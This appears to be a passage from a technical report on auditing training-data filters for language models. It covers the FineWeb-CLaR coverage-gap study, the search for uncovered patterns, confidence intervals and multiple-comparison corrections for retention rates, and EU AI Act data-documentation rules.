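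Studies of annotation budgets usually don't divide the money between groups. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) divides it between example answers and preference pairs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared preference data from people and from language models. They found that \$200 to \$400 of synthetic data was enough for high win rates, and that human data needed a budget about 100 times larger to catch up on helpfulness. If the same were true in Hausa or Yoruba, achieving equal errors across languages would cost much less. But language models write and judge less well in such languages, so a developer would first need people who speak them to check the quality of the synthetic data.

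## FineWeb-CLaR: finding coverage gaps in training data

Developers need to know where the coverage gaps are before they can set quotas. A *coverage gap* is a group, or a combination such as a region and a topic, with too little data to train or test a model on. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for these gaps in FineWeb and FineWeb2, which together contain 30.9 billion web documents.

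Both corpora are organized by language, so the researchers added labels for region and topic. A program inferred the region from clues in each document's web address, such as the ending ".fr" or a folder named "uk". It found a region for 25.61% of the documents. For topics, the researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each *locale*, meaning a language in a particular region, such as Arabic in Egypt. They excluded locales with fewer than 500 suitable documents, leaving 5,954 locales. A program grouped each locale's documents into topics and matched the topics to 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, dialects, and norms and morals. Two of the researchers also labelled 277 cultural benchmarks using the same languages, regions and categories.

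They then checked whether each combination of region and category, or *cell*, had at least 50 documents and at least one benchmark. Dividing the world into 19 large regions gave 266 cells. All had enough documents, although the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. No benchmark covered 56 of the cells (21%), and 34 of those were in the Caribbean, Central America, Central Asia and Middle Africa.

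The researchers repeated the check with locales instead of large regions. They found that 7.7% of cells had neither enough documents nor a benchmark, and another 63.9% had enough documents but no benchmark. Most gaps are therefore in testing, even in large locales. British English, the largest with 1.33 billion documents, has no benchmark for eight of the 14 categories. Missing benchmarks also affect data selection, because developers often tune filters on benchmark scores.

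### Why language labels hide gaps

Most English documents don't come from the Caribbean, but most documents from the Caribbean are in English. The table shows this for five regions.

| Region | English documents | Documents in the region's other main languages | Share of the region's documents in those languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million | 5% |
| Oceania | 719.0 million | 0.3 million | under 1% |
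| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million | 5% |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million | 60% |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million | 76% |

FineWeb contains about 26 billion English documents. If a filter removed every English document labelled Caribbean, the English total would fall by only 0.3%, and an audit by language would show almost no change. Setting a separate threshold for each language would not catch this kind of loss either.

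Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared how documents from pairs of locales that share a language were distributed across the 14 categories. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the distance was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, 0.071 between Indian and American English, and 0.028 between the two Portuguese locales. Two random halves of one locale's documents were nearly always less than 0.002 apart, so sampling noise can't explain these distances.

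They are still small, and a few websites might cause them. In 34% of locales, more than half of the documents came from one website. Random halves of a locale contain the same websites, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the result would change with different websites.

### How reliable are the labels?

To test the region labels, the researchers compared them with the locale that a page declares in its code. The two matched for 41.4% of high-confidence labels, 16.1% of medium-confidence labels and 9.6% of low-confidence labels. These figures measure only agreement, since nobody verifies the declared locale either, but they are too low to support claims about a small region.

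Three quarters of the documents have no region label, and the missing labels are not evenly distributed. An earlier version of the audit included only a sample of the English documents. Comparing its counts with the final ones suggests that the program found a region for about 19% of English documents and 58% of the others. English sites probably use general endings such as ".com" more often. Within a region, the audit therefore undercounts English documents more than documents in other languages. This might be why the largest locale is British English rather than American English.

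The topic labels are even weaker. On average, the matching program gave a topic's most likely category a probability of 12.4%, compared with 7.1% for an even spread over 14 categories. The researchers had a language model review every topic whose highest probability was below 50%, which was 99.97% of them. The model changed 7.1% of the labels it reviewed.

Two people also labelled 100 topics and settled on a single category for 85 of them. The program's original label matched theirs for 16 of the 85, and the language model's label matched for 19 (22.4%). The language model's review therefore hardly improved the labels, although the two people's initial agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25).

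These errors affect the 7.7% figure most. Because the probabilities are so flat, the program spreads each topic's documents almost evenly over all 14 categories. Chichewa in Malawi has 546 documents, or 39 per category if the split is even, so all 14 cells fall below the minimum of 50. A locale's gaps therefore mainly reflect how many documents it has. The result changes completely if each topic counts only towards the category chosen for it.

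| Locale-level cells | Topics spread over all categories (published result) | Each topic in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and benchmark | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Documents only | 63.9% | 34.0% |
| Benchmark only | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 7.7% | 37.6% |

The 21% figure for large regions is more robust. When Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly changed the topic labels thousands of times, every regional cell always had far more than 50 documents. The 21% figure depends instead on how people labelled the benchmarks.

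Sampling can also create false gaps. In the earlier version, the whole Caribbean seemed to lack both documents and benchmarks. The researchers attribute this mainly to keeping only about one in 50 English documents. That can't be the full explanation, because the sample still had 1.4 million English documents from the Caribbean, far more than 50 per category. Still, an auditor who samples groups at different rates has to scale the counts back up before comparing them.

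### Finding gaps in combinations

A dataset can have enough examples in Hausa and enough examples about safety, but almost none about safety in Hausa. Checking every combination becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten attributes with five values each produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations to count, because each attribute can also be left unspecified.

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a faster search in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They call a combination a *pattern*, and a pattern is uncovered if fewer than a minimum number of items match it. They suggest a minimum of about 30, a common rule of thumb in statistics. If a pattern is uncovered, every narrower version of it is too, so a program can skip those. It only has to report the *maximal* uncovered patterns, those that become covered if any one of their conditions is dropped.

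Suppose a small alignment dataset has the following examples.

| Language | Subject | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Medicine | 300 | 80 |
| English | Law | 250 | 60 |
| Hausa | Medicine | 40 | 5 |
| Hausa | Law | 35 | 10 |

There are 90 examples in Hausa and 155 harmful requests, so neither looks scarce alone. But only 15 examples are harmful requests in Hausa, below the threshold of 30. The program reports this pattern and doesn't need to count medicine and law separately. If there were fewer than 30 Hausa examples, it would report "Hausa" and skip all eight narrower patterns.

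The paper's DeepDiver algorithm saves more time by moving through the patterns in both directions. It adds conditions until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then drops conditions for as long as the pattern stays uncovered. The resulting pattern is maximal, so the program can rule out every broader or narrower one. No method can be fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially.

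Asudeh and colleagues also studied how to fill the gaps with as few new items as possible. In the example, 15 more harmful requests in Hausa would be enough, but reaching 30 in each subject would take 45. When gaps overlap, one new item can help fill several. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximate method. People still have to remove combinations that make no sense and decide which gaps matter.

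The minimum of 30 is also only a starting point. It comes from rules about sample sizes, and the paper's experiments used tables of records, not text. A language model may need many more examples to learn a behaviour, or fewer if it can transfer what it learned in another language.

The search finds gaps but does not identify their cause. To study a selection rule, a developer can run the search once on the whole pool and once on the items the rule kept. The rule created any gap that appears only in the second run.

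### Auditing a selection rule

FineWeb and FineWeb2 contain only text that survived filtering, so an audit of them can't show what the filters removed. A developer who has the original pool can do a more complete audit:

1. Log every item's scores, its group labels and the filter that removed it. If the pool is too large to store, keep a random sample of the removed items and record the sampling rate.
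2. Count each group before and after every filter. Include combinations of groups if the search for uncovered patterns finds any that matter.
3. Calculate each group's retention rate and its ratio to the rate of a reference group, with an interval for both.
4. Correct for the number of groups compared.
5. Have speakers of the language or dialect review a sample of removed and kept items without knowing which are which.
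6. Repeat the counts with a looser and a stricter cutoff.

The intervals matter because many groups are small. Suppose a filter keeps 19 of 50 Hausa items (38%) and 5,000 of 10,000 English items (50%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.76, which would fail the four-fifths rule. To get an approximate 95% interval, divide and multiply this ratio by e^(1.96*s*), where

s = √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂)

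Here *n* is the number of items in each group and *k* is the number kept. In the example, *s* is 0.18 and the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.08, so the filter might keep Hausa items anywhere from about half as often as English ones to slightly more often than English ones. The table shows how the intervals narrow as the number of Hausa items grows, if the rates stay the same. The intervals for the retention rate use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than the simplest formula does.

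| Hausa items | Kept | Interval for the retention rate | Interval for the ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 26% to 52% | 0.53 to 1.08 |
| 500 | 190 | 34% to 42% | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 1,900 | 37% to 39% | 0.73 to 0.79 |

With 500 items, the developer can be fairly sure that the filter keeps Hausa less often, but not that it fails the four-fifths rule. Establishing that failure takes thousands of items, because the ratio of 0.76 is so close to the rule's threshold of 0.80.

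If the 50 items are all the Hausa data in the pool, 38% is exactly what the filter kept. The interval describes how the filter would probably treat more text of the same kind, assuming that the items are independent. If half of them come from one website, the uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. The developer can account for this by repeatedly drawing whole websites at random, instead of single items, and recalculating the ratio each time.

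Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a filter treated 100 groups exactly like the reference group, about five would still show a significant gap at the usual 5% level. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 5% by the number of comparisons. With 100 groups, the interval for the 50 Hausa items would widen to 0.40–1.43.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. For each group, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The developer then ranks the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest. With 100 groups, the p-value limit is 0.0005 for the first, 0.001 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The developer finds the last group within its limit and flags it and all the groups before it. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flagged groups will be false alarms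 on average.

Any correction makes it easier to miss a real loss in a small group. Even without one, if the true retention rate were 40% in a group and 50% in English, a test on 50 items from that group would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. About 200 items would raise that to 80%. Developers should therefore report the interval for every group, since a group without a significant gap may have too few items to reveal one.

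### What the reviewers add

You can't tell from retention rates whether the filter removed good items, so speakers of each language have to judge the removed items. Suppose the filter keeps 380 of 1,000 Hausa items and 500 of 1,000 English ones, and reviewers rate 90% of the kept items in both languages as good. They would still have to rate the 620 Hausa and 500 English items it removed to find out how many of those were good.

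| Language | Good items among those removed | Good items in the pool | Share of good items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 500 | 90% |
| Hausa, if few removed items are good | 10% | 404 | 85% |
| Hausa, if many removed items are good | 30% | 528 | 65% |

If 10% of the removed Hausa items are good, most of the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if 30% are good, the filter is much worse at recognizing good Hausa. Paired texts can then help show whether the language itself affects the score. For dialects, the reviewers should also check the group labels, which can be wrong more than half the time.

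If a filter uses scores, the developer can easily try another cutoff because the log already contains the scores. The results of later filters are harder to predict. Those filters did not process the items that an earlier one removed, so the developer has to run them again. Reinforcement learning needs its own log of dropped prompts because the filter drops different prompts as the model improves.

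### What outsiders can audit

Outsiders can do much of this audit if the original pool is public and the developer has described the rule. Researchers measured the effects of C4's word list and rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier this way. Outsiders can also compare a group's share in two published versions of a corpus when one is filtered from the other, as FineWeb-Edu is from FineWeb.

When only the finished dataset is public, outsiders can count the items in each group and look for uncovered patterns, but they can't tell whether a filter removed the missing data or nobody collected it. If they have only the scorer, they can test it on their own texts, but they won't know how many real items fall near the cutoff. If they have only the model, they can measure how well it works for each group but can't trace a weakness back to a selection rule.

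### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets data-quality rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some systems for biometrics and the administration of justice. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes Article 10 as requiring training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The law firm CMS adds that the data must have appropriate statistical properties. Article 10 doesn't set a minimum share or retention rate for any group. Under *Article 42*, a system is presumed to meet one of these requirements, Article 10(4), if its data reflects the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use.

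*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of Article 10 in July 2026 but not the wording on representativeness. It also delayed the start of Article 10, which will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws. Article 10 doesn't cover a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

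The Omnibus also made some audits easier. Measuring how a filter treats text by or about an ethnic or religious group can involve sensitive personal data, which EU law normally restricts. A new Article 4a lets developers of any AI system or model use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For example, they may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. The article doesn't require these checks for general-purpose models.

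Developers of general-purpose models have a different duty, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse the model's training data is, so that they can guard against discrimination and protect linguistic diversity.

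The required details are too general for that. The table compares them with what an audit of selection rules would need.

| Information | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Languages | A description of the languages covered, with a focus on official EU languages, but no shares |
| Regions and demographic groups | A description, if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give |
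| Pages the developer crawled | A description that includes their geography, languages and demographics, and a list of the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Filters against illegal content | A general description |
| Filters that improve the model's abilities | Nothing under the heading on removing illegal content |

Developers who used only part of a large public dataset must describe their general approach to selection. But they don't have to publish what they removed, and the sizes they report are for the data left after filtering, so they could comply fully without calculating retention rates.

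The rule on naming datasets is also of little use for alignment data. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, that they used. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so even a large collection of example answers will usually fall far below that limit. For smaller datasets, developers need only give a general description, including the languages "where applicable". The list of domains is more useful to outsiders, who could use the web addresses to estimate which regions it covers, as Al Ghussin and colleagues did. But a list of the largest domains would leave out many of the small local sites where gaps are most likely.
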